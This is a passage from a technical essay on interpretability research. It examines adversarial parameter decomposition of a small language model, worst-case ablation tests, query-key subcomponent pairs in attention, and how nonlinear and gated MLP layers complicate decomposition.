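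Even when the answer is unique, the reply doesn't explain why a subcomponent matters on one input and not on another. Removing the subcomponent shows that the output depends on it. To find out which subcomponents will matter on a new prompt, a reader must run the predictor or repeat the removals, and neither gives a reason. The reason lies in the model's own attention, gates and later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can respond strongly to the activations and still have low importance because later parts of the network suppress its effect.

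They also suspect that a better predictor would give more accurate importances, so poor results could come from either the subcomponents or the predictor. For particular behaviours, they optimise the importances after training, and comparing those values with the predictor's would help to separate the two causes. Another useful test would be to replace the predictor with one threshold per subcomponent, as in the toy networks, and measure how much the reconstruction loss rises. If it hardly changed, the large predictor would be just a convenience for training, and each selection could be explained as simply as in the superposition network.

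## Testing the selection against worst-case removals

Running the model with only the selected components is a weak test of a selection. A decomposition can pass this test on every training input, using only a few components each time, and its components can sum to the network's weights, even if it describes nothing that the network does.

### Why matching the output is not enough

The lookup table from the first section, with its separate component for each training input, is the clearest example. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on the 67-million-parameter language model, inventing these components requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so the components can't show how the network computes its outputs. The table also has no component for a new input.

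Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 2. The correct decomposition is one component of 2. A lookup table for two data points has a component of 2 for each, plus an unused component of −2 so that the components sum to the original weight. On either data point, the matching component alone gives the correct output. But if the other data point's component is half active, the weight becomes 3 and the output is 50 percent too large.

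The table therefore does not meet the paper's requirement of mechanistic faithfulness, which is that unimportant components can be removed in any combination, fully or partly.

This requirement also lets us combine explanations. Suppose the components in S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. Their union contains the important components for both inputs, so it should work for both:

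f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

In the lookup table, the union has a weight of 4 and doubles both outputs. With a faithful decomposition, explanations of single prompts could be merged into an account of a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and those accounts into larger ones. If the explanations could not be merged, the fixed components would only give a separate description of each input, which is roughly what the no-parts objection predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to merge explanations in this way.

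### Searching for the worst masks

SPD tests removals with random masks, so it can miss harmful combinations. Suppose an input has 20 unselected subcomponents, of which ten add 1 to an output and ten subtract 1. Their total is zero whether all are on or all are off. Random masks give an average squared error of about 1.7, but removing only the ten that subtract leaves a total of 10, for a squared error of 100. The chance that random masks come close to this combination, with all ten adding subcomponents above 0.9 and all ten subtracting ones below 0.1, is one in 10²⁰.

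Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in the 2026 paper, searches for such combinations deliberately. It uses SPD's mask formula, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the subcomponent's importance, but chooses each r by gradient ascent. Each step moves every r in the direction that increases the error, then clips it to the range from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so the search can't change that mask. VPD then trains the decomposition to reduce the error under the masks it finds.

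A thorough new search for every batch would take too much compute, so VPD keeps one set of r values throughout training and updates it three times per batch. This continuing search might get stuck and stop finding harmful masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the finished decomposition with new searches that take more steps.

VPD also handles the faithfulness condition differently. For each weight matrix W, it defines a leftover matrix

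Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

so that the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to W. Δ has an importance of zero on every input, and the search can remove it like any other unimportant part. Training combines five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
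| Importance | High importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | The mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The losses have very different scales, so their weights don't show which one matters most. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks mainly to prevent training from stalling early on.

The frequency loss addresses a gap in the definition of a simple part, which is that two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance loss is the same whether or not they are separated. Suppose one subcomponent serves two mechanisms, each of which matters at four different positions in a batch. It is important at eight positions, and splitting it would give two subcomponents that are important at four each. The frequency loss for a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions is proportional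 to s log₂(1 + s). Leaving out the constant, splitting lowers the total from 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6.

The problem seems to occur in practice. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that took part in one computation when the activations pointed along the reading direction and in an unrelated one when they pointed the opposite way. They justify the logarithm by arguing that a subcomponent needs more precise values if more inputs depend on it, but they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best.

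### How well the decomposed language model holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's four layers, but not its embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents and, at the end, counted 9,972 as live because their average importance was above one in a million. The first layer had 3,709 live subcomponents and the second only 848, and the researchers suspect that the second layer's decomposition is partly faulty.

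The loss depends on which subcomponents are on:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss. A model improves slowly late in training, so this measure exaggerates small differences near the top of the table. A rise in loss of only 0.01 corresponds to almost 18 percent less compute.

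Random masks give a lower loss than the selected subcomponents alone, so the subcomponents judged unimportant still contribute something useful. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately did not train directly for good results with the selected subcomponents alone, because they found that a decomposition can easily learn to get almost perfect results this way without capturing more of the model's computation.

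For comparison, they cite earlier work in which replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with those of a sparse autoencoder recovered 10 percent of the training compute. VPD recovers 8 to 27 percent when it masks the whole model. The two models differ enormously in size, and the comparison, which appears to favour VPD, assumes that both used their training compute about equally well.

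Worst-case masks change the model's predictions much more than random masks do. KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they match. Random masks on a random subset of the matrices give about 0.24. A search for harmful masks reaches 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so the searches of 160 and 320 steps make the model much worse than a uniform guess without removing anything the decomposition counts as important.

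Still, the adversarial loss helps. A decomposition trained without it did worse than random guessing under adversarial masks and had a much higher loss when the unimportant subcomponents were mostly switched off. Adversarial training seems to have made harmful combinations harder to find but not to have eliminated them.

These scores come from the team that developed the method. Mayner reused the released losses and model recipes but changed only how subcomponents were grouped, so the experiment doesn't independently check the robustness results.

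### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the original model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". To find out which subcomponents matter for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and optimised new importances for the prompt in two ways. One procedure used the importances as the only masks, so each subcomponent it dropped was off. The other also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks.

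The simpler procedure kept 14 subcomponents, and the stricter one kept 158. The 14 predict the bracket correctly when everything else is off, but fail completely under adversarial masks. They form an understandable mechanism, in which attention carries information about the open bracket forward and later MLP layers turn it into a prediction. This mechanism is a real part of the computation, since removing two of its MLP subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, with much of the lost probability going to other closing symbols.

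The best evidence for the stricter, adversarial test is that it correctly identified a dependence on the second layer's attention that the simpler test missed. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that attention layer's selected output subcomponents at the last position of the original model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part version. With the importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1, as if this attention layer were unnecessary. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

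A large drop after a removal doesn't always mean that the removed part does something specific to the task. In the last attention layer, removing a single output subcomponent destroyed the prediction, while removing all the others lowered it only to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the single subcomponent mostly sets the usual size of the activations.

The same pattern appeared with "The princess lost her crown", where the original model assigns 0.586 to "her" after "lost". Six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else was off, 0.969 under random masks and less than 0.0005 under adversarial masks. Choosing the subcomponents with random masks kept 14, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. The stricter procedure kept 150 and held the probability at 0.443.

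The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when everything else is off, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. This matters when a search switches those parts on. The six subcomponents also work on a related prompt about a lady, so their success isn't limited to one sentence, but they leave out much of what keeps the original model's prediction stable.

Small sets often predict the right token more confidently than the original model does, which Bushnaq and colleagues also regard as a warning sign. This sign is less informative than it seems, because the pruning rewards a high probability for the right token, not agreement with the original model. The 150-part set also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is turned off.

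They suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking without an adversarial search. This is plausible, although the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. The problem matters for anyone who claims that the remaining parts play no role, but not for someone who only wants to know which parts suffice for an answer.

### More subcomponents, new seeds and transcoders

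Feature splitting is a milder form of the lookup table, in which a decomposition with more available parts replaces one general part with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD for this by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count includes subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens, so it differs from the 9,972 above. Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position also stayed about the same.

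They compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active features. A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer's output, while a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. For both kinds, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

A second test measured how many parts have more than one close match in a larger decomposition. These made up 57.0 percent of the features in a small per-layer transcoder but only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The low VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because many subcomponents probably have no close match at all. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between writing directions, and even when VPD is repeated at the same size with a new random seed, the average similarity of the best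 match is only 0.48. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting.

The differences between seeds also matter for whether there is a single correct set of fixed parts. The average best match between seeds was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one subcomponents, compared with 0.13 and 0.01 before training, so the runs do partly agree. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When they were trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent may be a useful part of one description without being the only correct part.

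They also compared how much the loss rises when VPD or transcoders replace all four MLP layers. With each method's standard training, VPD had a smaller rise for a given number of active parts. But the transcoders had trained to imitate each layer separately, while VPD had trained on the final output. When the transcoders trained on the final output too, VPD's general advantage disappeared. The results now depended on whether each transcoder read the original model's activations or activations already altered by the transcoders before it:

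| Method | Rise in loss, original activations | Rise in loss, altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the condition they were trained for and failed badly under the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. VPD doesn't have this weakness, partly because its training covers many different combinations of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues did not report training transcoders on a mixture of the two conditions. Doing so would help show how much of VPD's stability comes from varied training and how much from using the model's own weights.

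### How much robustness to demand

Requiring complete robustness would rule out some decompositions that seem correct. A network with superposition can hold more circuits than it has neurons and use only a few on each input. The inactive circuits still add a little noise. Suppose 400 of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.2, because most of the noise cancels. A search that removes only the circuits that subtract would raise the total to about 2, which might change the output even though no inactive circuit matters on its own.

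The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example with 20 subcomponents, so we can't tell harmless noise from a mistake in the decomposition by the size of the error alone. But the signs of random noise change from input to input, so a combination of removals chosen for one input would usually do little on another. If the decomposition had a systematic mistake, the same combination could do damage on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the evaluation search to use the same r values for every text in a batch.

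The search that reached a divergence of 40.2 had to find removals that worked across 128 texts at once, so it probably exploited more than the noise in a single input. This makes the poor results of the long searches harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the decomposition less robust than they would like and expect that much higher robustness is achievable.

The test may also be too strict because VPD groups subcomponents into larger components only after training. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, a fair test would scale them together, but the search can remove one and keep the other. It isn't known how much of the measured fragility comes from this.

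Bushnaq and colleagues propose a practical standard: a decomposition is robust enough if the removals people actually make, on the inputs they care about, are unlikely to be harmful. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same, and is unlikely to choose the combination of removals that an adversarial search would. This standard is reasonable for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use. A decomposition that is good enough for removing biology may not be able to show that a model has no hidden way of producing some behaviour.

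Bushnaq and colleagues' editing experiment gives only modest support by this standard. They changed the writing direction of one subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but small adapter matrices trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the adapters still had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons, but more in other text. The researchers had also picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

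Part of the difficulty is that VPD mostly labels each subcomponent as either important or not, although subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. One proposal is to train the predictor to estimate how accurate a description has to be before each subcomponent must be included. The same decomposition could then give a short list of subcomponents for a rough account of an input and a longer list for an account that has to withstand more removals.

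## Explaining an attention pattern with fixed components

A query has an effect only when the model compares it with keys, so knowing that a query subcomponent matters at some word is not enough to explain which words the model attends to. To explain an attention pattern with fixed parts, we have to study pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix.

### Splitting a score into pairs

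In one attention head, let x be the activations at the position that is attending and y those at a position it might attend to. Up to a constant, the attention score is the inner product of the query W_Q x and the key W_K y. Bushnaq and colleagues replace both matrices with their subcomponents. Suppose query subcomponent c reads from the direction V_c and writes to U_c, while key subcomponent d reads from T_d and writes to S_d. Then

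W_Q x = Σ_c U_c (V_cᵀx) and W_K y = Σ_d S_d (T_dᵀy)

and multiplying out the inner product gives

score = Σ_c Σ_d (V_cᵀx) · (U_cᵀS_d) · (T_dᵀy)

Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly each token's activations point along the reading directions, and the middle factor measures how well the writing directions match. If any factor is zero, the pair adds nothing. The sum omits the leftover matrices, which training keeps small.

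For example, suppose x has readings of 2 and 0.5 for two query subcomponents, and y has readings of 3 and −1 for two key subcomponents. Suppose also that the middle factor is 0.5 for the first query and first key subcomponents, 1 for the second query and second key subcomponents, and 0 for the other two pairs. The nonzero contributions are then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 and 0.5 × 1 × (−1) = −0.5, and the score is their sum, 2.5.

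The 67-million-parameter model has six heads per layer, and most query and key subcomponents have weights in all of them. A subcomponent reads from the same direction for every head but writes a different vector into each, so a query-key pair has a separate middle factor in each head. The examples below come from layer 1, the model's second layer, since numbering starts at zero. It has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. The researchers suspect this layer's decomposition is partly faulty, so a better one might change the details.

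### What the weights fix and what the tokens supply

The score must also depend on word order. The model uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the text. The middle factor becomes U_cᵀR_τS_d, where R_τ is a rotation that depends only on τ, the distance between the two positions in tokens. In a single plane that rotates by 30 degrees per token, a pair with identical unit-length writing directions has a factor of 1 at distance 0, 0.87 at distance 1, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. A real head combines many planes that rotate at different speeds, so the weights alone can make a pair's factor larger for nearby tokens or for distant ones.

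Bushnaq and colleagues convert this middle factor into a measure called static interaction strength. Doubling V_c and halving U_c leaves a subcomponent unchanged, so they multiply the factor by the lengths of V_c and T_d. Flipping both of a subcomponent's directions also leaves it unchanged, so the sign of the raw factor means nothing on its own. To fix the sign, they average each subcomponent's reading over the tokens where it is important and multiply the factor by the sign of that average. They then standardise the results within each head, because each head has its own softmax.

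The measure therefore takes one piece of information from data. This is harmless if a subcomponent's reading nearly always has the same sign. But if the reading is +3 on some tokens and −2 on others, the average may be positive, and the static measure would then have the wrong sign on the −2 tokens. The subcomponents described earlier that seemed to serve unrelated computations in opposite directions would cause this problem.

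The data-dependent interaction strength is the pair's whole term in the sum, calculated for two particular tokens. It doesn't need an average sign, because flipping both directions of a subcomponent reverses the sign of two factors, which leaves their product the same. Static strength is useful for finding candidate pairs, and data-dependent strength is useful for checking which of them contribute on a given prompt.

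### Recent tokens and syntax boundaries

| Pair in layer 1 | Where the query part matters | Where the key part matters | Attention it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 316, key 329 | 96.7% of tokens | 99.8% of tokens | To the previous token and other recent ones |
| Query 316, key 119 | 96.7% of tokens | 16% of tokens | To earlier punctuation, brackets and newlines |
| Query 308, keys 218 and 485 | Forms of "to be" and similar verbs, after certain words | "it", "there" and "here" | From the verb back to that word |

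Head 1 of this layer puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also favour it. Query 316 and key 329 are the subcomponents with the largest weights in their matrices. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. Since both subcomponents are active almost everywhere, the pair directs attention mainly through how its contribution changes with distance.

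When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average attention pattern. Query 316 also belongs to other pairs, so this result alone doesn't show that the behaviour depends on its pairing with key 329. But subtracting only that pair's contribution from the attention scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens in their example prompts. One fixed pair therefore describes this behaviour better than any single head does, and there is little need to select components for each input because the pair is in use at nearly every position.

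Query 316 also interacts strongly with key 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair is strongest at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. Query 316 is almost always active, so whether this pair contributes depends on which tokens came earlier. The list of important query subcomponents would be the same whether a head attended to the last word or to a comma ten words back.

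The evidence for this second behaviour is weaker because it comes from the interaction strengths and from comparing the real attention patterns with those the pair would produce alone, not from removing the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that information about boundaries helps the model close brackets and keep track of quotations. The bracket prediction in the previous section did depend on this layer's attention, which fits the suggestion but doesn't show that this pair was responsible.

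### The same verb after "it" and after "she"

Query 308 has a high activation on most copula verbs, which link a subject to a description, such as "seem", "remain" and the forms of "to be". But it is usually important only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there was a risk". It is usually unimportant in phrases such as "he was excited", even though its activation there is also high, so its activation doesn't determine its importance.

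The difference comes from the keys. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both have a strong static interaction with query 308, mainly in head 3 and less so in head 5. Suppose "is" has a reading of 4 for query 308, and the middle factor with key 218 is 0.5. If an earlier "it" has a reading of 3 for key 218, the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the score. If the earlier word is "she", with a reading of 0, the pair adds nothing. The weights and the activation at "is" are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the pair affects the attention.

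This answers part of the objection to fixed groups. The two subcomponents stay the same, but only some texts contain tokens that activate both. A method still has to take both positions into account to select the right parts, as in the earlier example with two occurrences of "bank".

The pair with key 218 is also cruder than a grammatical label would suggest. It responds to "it is" whether "it" refers to something or is a dummy subject, as in "it is raining". It can also direct attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Key 485 partly overlaps with key 218 but misses some cases, such as the "it" in "make it probable". Bushnaq and colleagues inferred these roles by examining activations and attention patterns. Because the keys overlap, a removal test would need to remove them together as well as separately.

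Averaged curvature would handle this case badly. The gradient that reaches the query at "is" depends on the earlier words, because it is a weighted sum of the keys that "is" could attend to. K-FAC averages that gradient separately from the activation at "is". Suppose 10 percent of tokens are copula verbs with a squared reading of 1 for query 308, and all other tokens have a reading of 0. Suppose also that the squared gradient along the query's writing direction is 1 at the 20 percent of these verbs that follow "it" or "there", and 0 everywhere else. The true average curvature is 0.02, but K-FAC gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. K-FAC underestimates the subcomponent's curvature by a factor of ten because the separate averages lose the link between the verb and the earlier word.

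### What the sum of pairs leaves out

Contributions from pairs add up to the score, but not to the share of attention. Suppose a head chooses between two sources with equal scores, so each gets 50 percent. A pair that adds 2 to the first source's score raises its share to 88 percent. A second pair that adds another 2 raises it only to 98 percent. The two pairs contribute equally to the score, but how much of the attention we attribute to each depends on the order in which we add them. A pair that affects only the second source's score can also lower the first source's share. Explaining why a head attends to one word therefore requires the scores of the other words.

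The information a head moves depends on its value and output matrices, not on its query-key pairs. These matrices differ between heads even when the same query-key pair directs attention in several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that different heads read from and write to during previous-token attention. The reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the writing directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. This weakly suggests that the heads use the same rule for where to attend but mostly move different information.

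To find which value subcomponents go with a key, the researchers measured how often each value subcomponent and the key were important at the same token. Four value subcomponents were among those most closely associated with both keys 218 and 485, while a fifth was associated only with key 485. These are correlations, and the researchers have not traced how later layers use what the values carry. They also have not yet studied how subcomponents combine across several attention layers.

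The method groups subcomponents into larger components by correlating their importances at the same position, which doesn't help here because query 308 matters at the verb and key 218 at an earlier word. The two may rarely be important at the same token, so the method could put them in separate components even if they always worked together. The pairs above came from inspecting the static interactions by hand. A grouping that accounted for links between positions would better test whether a whole attention mechanism can be one fixed component.

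### Splitting the activations instead

The main alternative is to split the activations and leave the matrices whole. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as sums of features, which are fixed directions with strengths that vary by token. If feature i has direction f_i and strength a_i at the attending position, and feature j has direction f_j and strength b_j at the other position, the pair contributes

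a_i b_j · f_iᵀW_QᵀW_K f_j

to the score. Further terms cover a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With these terms included, the sum is exact, but it would be equally exact for an arbitrary set of directions. An exact sum is therefore no evidence for either kind of pair, and the useful evidence comes from changing the parts and observing the result.

Activation-based work is further along in this respect. Kamath and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on a prompt that first mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" seemed to combine a general match for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only in the attention-score calculations of about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally"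 and predicted generic aunts' names. They probably needed to change so many heads because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they conflicted. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side shifted attention from the first set of heads to the second and changed the answer from yes to no. This is better causal evidence about a content-dependent interaction than we have for query 308, but it comes from selected prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to have the same roles on all text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic tool meant for studying heads across the full range of data.

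Splitting the activations has gaps too. Kamath and colleagues expected position to matter in the Aunt Sally prompt but left its effect out of their analysis, whereas static interaction strength includes distance directly. They also acknowledge that explaining the scores doesn't fully explain how positions compete, and that they have to find important inhibitory effects by hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that this approach doesn't identify units of attention spread across several heads. The criticism is fair for the published case studies, which calculate interactions head by head, but other activation-based methods do try to find such units. Kamath and colleagues also experimented with multitoken transcoders, which replace attention layers and let a weighted combination of heads carry a single feature. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*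 (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of sparsely active heads that each write to one direction. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers have used these replacement heads to build circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. However, replacements introduce errors. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders over multitoken transcoders for their case studies because the transcoders' errors accumulated across layers.

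The two approaches can describe similar behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses features from crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, and divides each query and key into an average part and a part specific to the token. The interaction between the two average parts shows whether a head favours recent tokens, much like query 316 with key 329. The average query part and the specific key part together identify tokens that draw attention from all positions, like query 316 with key 119. The interaction between the two specific parts corresponds to query 308 with key 218. The specific query part and the average key part add the same amount to every score except for the effect of distance, so softmax cancels most of their contribution. This correspondence doesn't validate either set of parts, because any head's queries and keys can be divided this way. A more informative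 comparison would apply both methods to one model and remove the pairs that each ranks highest.

### Directions taken from the query-key matrix

In recent work, Franco and colleagues combine fixed directions in the weights with a selection for each prompt. The directions are the singular vectors of each head's combined query-key matrix. For a given prompt, they split the activations into the outputs of earlier parts of the model and measure what each output contributes along each direction. They rank these contributions by their estimated effect on the share of attention, then remove them one at a time until the share falls below a threshold. Unlike adding up scores, this method accounts for competition in the softmax.

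On the task of choosing between two names, the circuits for Gemma-2 2B had 87 components on average, compared with 688 for an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. The new version also identifies the contributions more precisely, so the better treatment of softmax may explain only part of the reduction. An automated test found a recognisable meaning for 63 percent of the contributions in GPT-2 small but only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test only requires a description to distinguish a contribution's strongest examples from random text, so even 63 percent is a modest result.

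Like the eigenvectors of averaged curvature, singular vectors are limited because they must be perpendicular and a head has only as many of them as it has dimensions. They can still line up with features in some cases. In the toy model of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a few singular directions accounted for the attention only when the relevant features were present. In the Pythia heads tested, attention generally became concentrated in fewer directions during training, but that test used a single prompt.

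Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for the directions that carry a feature the researcher has chosen. They average the product of query and key over pairs that match on the feature and over pairs that don't, holding everything else constant, and take the difference. In toy heads with enough dimensions, this recovered the correct number of directions for each feature. Swapping the keys' coordinates along the recovered directions for all the features moved attention from the original token to the target. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, they shared directions and the method no longer recovered the right number. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, the method can divide an attention score among the chosen features and show how much remains unexplained, but it cannot reveal interactions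 the researcher hasn't chosen to test.

Changing the model can also make attention easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Afterwards, explaining 90 percent of the measured influence between features took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. These explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original may have used its weights differently.

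## Handling gated and nonlinear MLP layers

An attention score is a product of two linear functions, so it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of subcomponents. MLP neurons are harder to split up because one subcomponent's input to a neuron changes how the neuron responds to another's. Even a correct list of the subcomponents in use on an input therefore doesn't show how they combine.

Suppose two subcomponents feed a ReLU neuron, and one adds 2 to its pre-activation while the other adds −3. The first alone produces an output of 2, and the second alone produces 0. Together they produce ReLU(−1), which is also 0, so the first subcomponent's effect disappears. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives about 1.95 for the first alone, −0.004 for the second alone, and −0.16 for both together.

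A description of this ReLU neuron based on learned importances would oddly leave out the first subcomponent but include the second, whose only role here is to block the first. The output stays at 0 as long as the second keeps at least two-thirds of its strength, regardless of how much the first is masked. The lowest importances that pass every mask test are therefore 0 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

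### Which subcomponents meet at the same neurons

This problem arises at the MLP output matrix, which comes after the neurons, and at the attention output matrix, which comes after the attention pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query, key, value and MLP input matrices instead receive linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs, apart from normalisation.

They give a theoretical reason to expect fewer interactions than the number of neurons suggests. If one MLP both looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and does arithmetic with months, it will make mistakes when the two circuits interfere with each other, so training should keep them from interacting. This is plausible for unrelated circuits, but the network needs an interaction when one piece of information should change the effect of another, as "not" does before "good".

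To measure interactions, Bushnaq and colleagues compare every pair of subcomponents c and c′ in an MLP's input matrix. Let U_ic be the weight with which c writes to neuron i, and let s_c be c's activation times its importance at one token position. The interaction is roughly

I_cc′ = (Σ_i |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σ_i U_ic²) × (Σ |s_c| |s_c′| / Σ s_c²)

where the sums in the second bracket run over positions. The first bracket is large if the two write to the same neurons, and the second is large if both are important, with large activations, at the same positions. Each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

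For example, suppose c writes to two neurons with weights 2 and 1, and c′ writes only to the second, with weight 1. Suppose c is in use at ten positions and c′ at five of them, always with s equal to 1. Then I_cc′ is 1/5 × 5/10 = 0.1, but I_c′c is 1 × 1 = 1. So c probably affects how the second neuron responds to c′ much more than c′ affects how it responds to c.

In layer 0, the model's first layer, most off-diagonal entries are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones connect subcomponents that the clustering method had already put in the same component. Others come from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Layer 1 has many more large entries, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that the layer's decomposition is faulty. They present these results as heatmaps and histograms and don't count the large entries.

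The paper calls the matrix "a crude and imprecise measure" and notes that it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output. The matrix also ignores signs. Contributions of +2 and +3 to a ReLU neuron add up to 5 with no interaction, but they score the same as +2 and −3. The matrix can also understate interactions, because hundreds of small entries in one row could together matter as much as one large entry. The layer 0 result is therefore mildly encouraging, but it can't establish that the interactions are simple.

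### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

For the bracket and pronoun prompts described earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs that connect the important subcomponents. The strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is

(∂a_t/∂a_s) · a_s · g_s

where a is a subcomponent's activation and g_s is the source's importance. This estimates how much the source contributed to the target on that prompt. They also average these values over the dataset to summarise typical connections, along with a second version that ignores the target's sign, because positive and negative influences can cancel in the average.

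They call the result an attribution graph and distinguish it from a computational graph, which would contain the function that turns the sources into the target. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 4 from one subcomponent and −1 from another, both fully important, and passes its output on with a weight of 1. The attributions are 4 and −1, which add up to the correct output of 3. On another prompt, the first contribution is still 4 but the second is −5, so the output is 0. Nobody could predict that from the first graph. A computational graph would contain the rule max(0, p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two contributions, which gives the correct output on both prompts.

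Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are incomplete for this reason. Like other gradient attributions, the edges can also be too weak where a nonlinearity is saturated. The researchers also note that VPD searches for a short description of the weights in use, which is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Even a list of only 14 subcomponents may leave a complicated function unexplained.

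### What gated layers add

All of this evidence comes from a model with ungated GELU layers, which, according to *Prox*, gated layers have largely superseded. In a gated MLP, let p₁ and p₂ be the contributions of two subcomponents of W_gate to a neuron's gate, and let v₁ and v₂ be the contributions of two subcomponents of W_up to its value. The neuron's output is

Swish(p₁ + p₂) · (v₁ + v₂)

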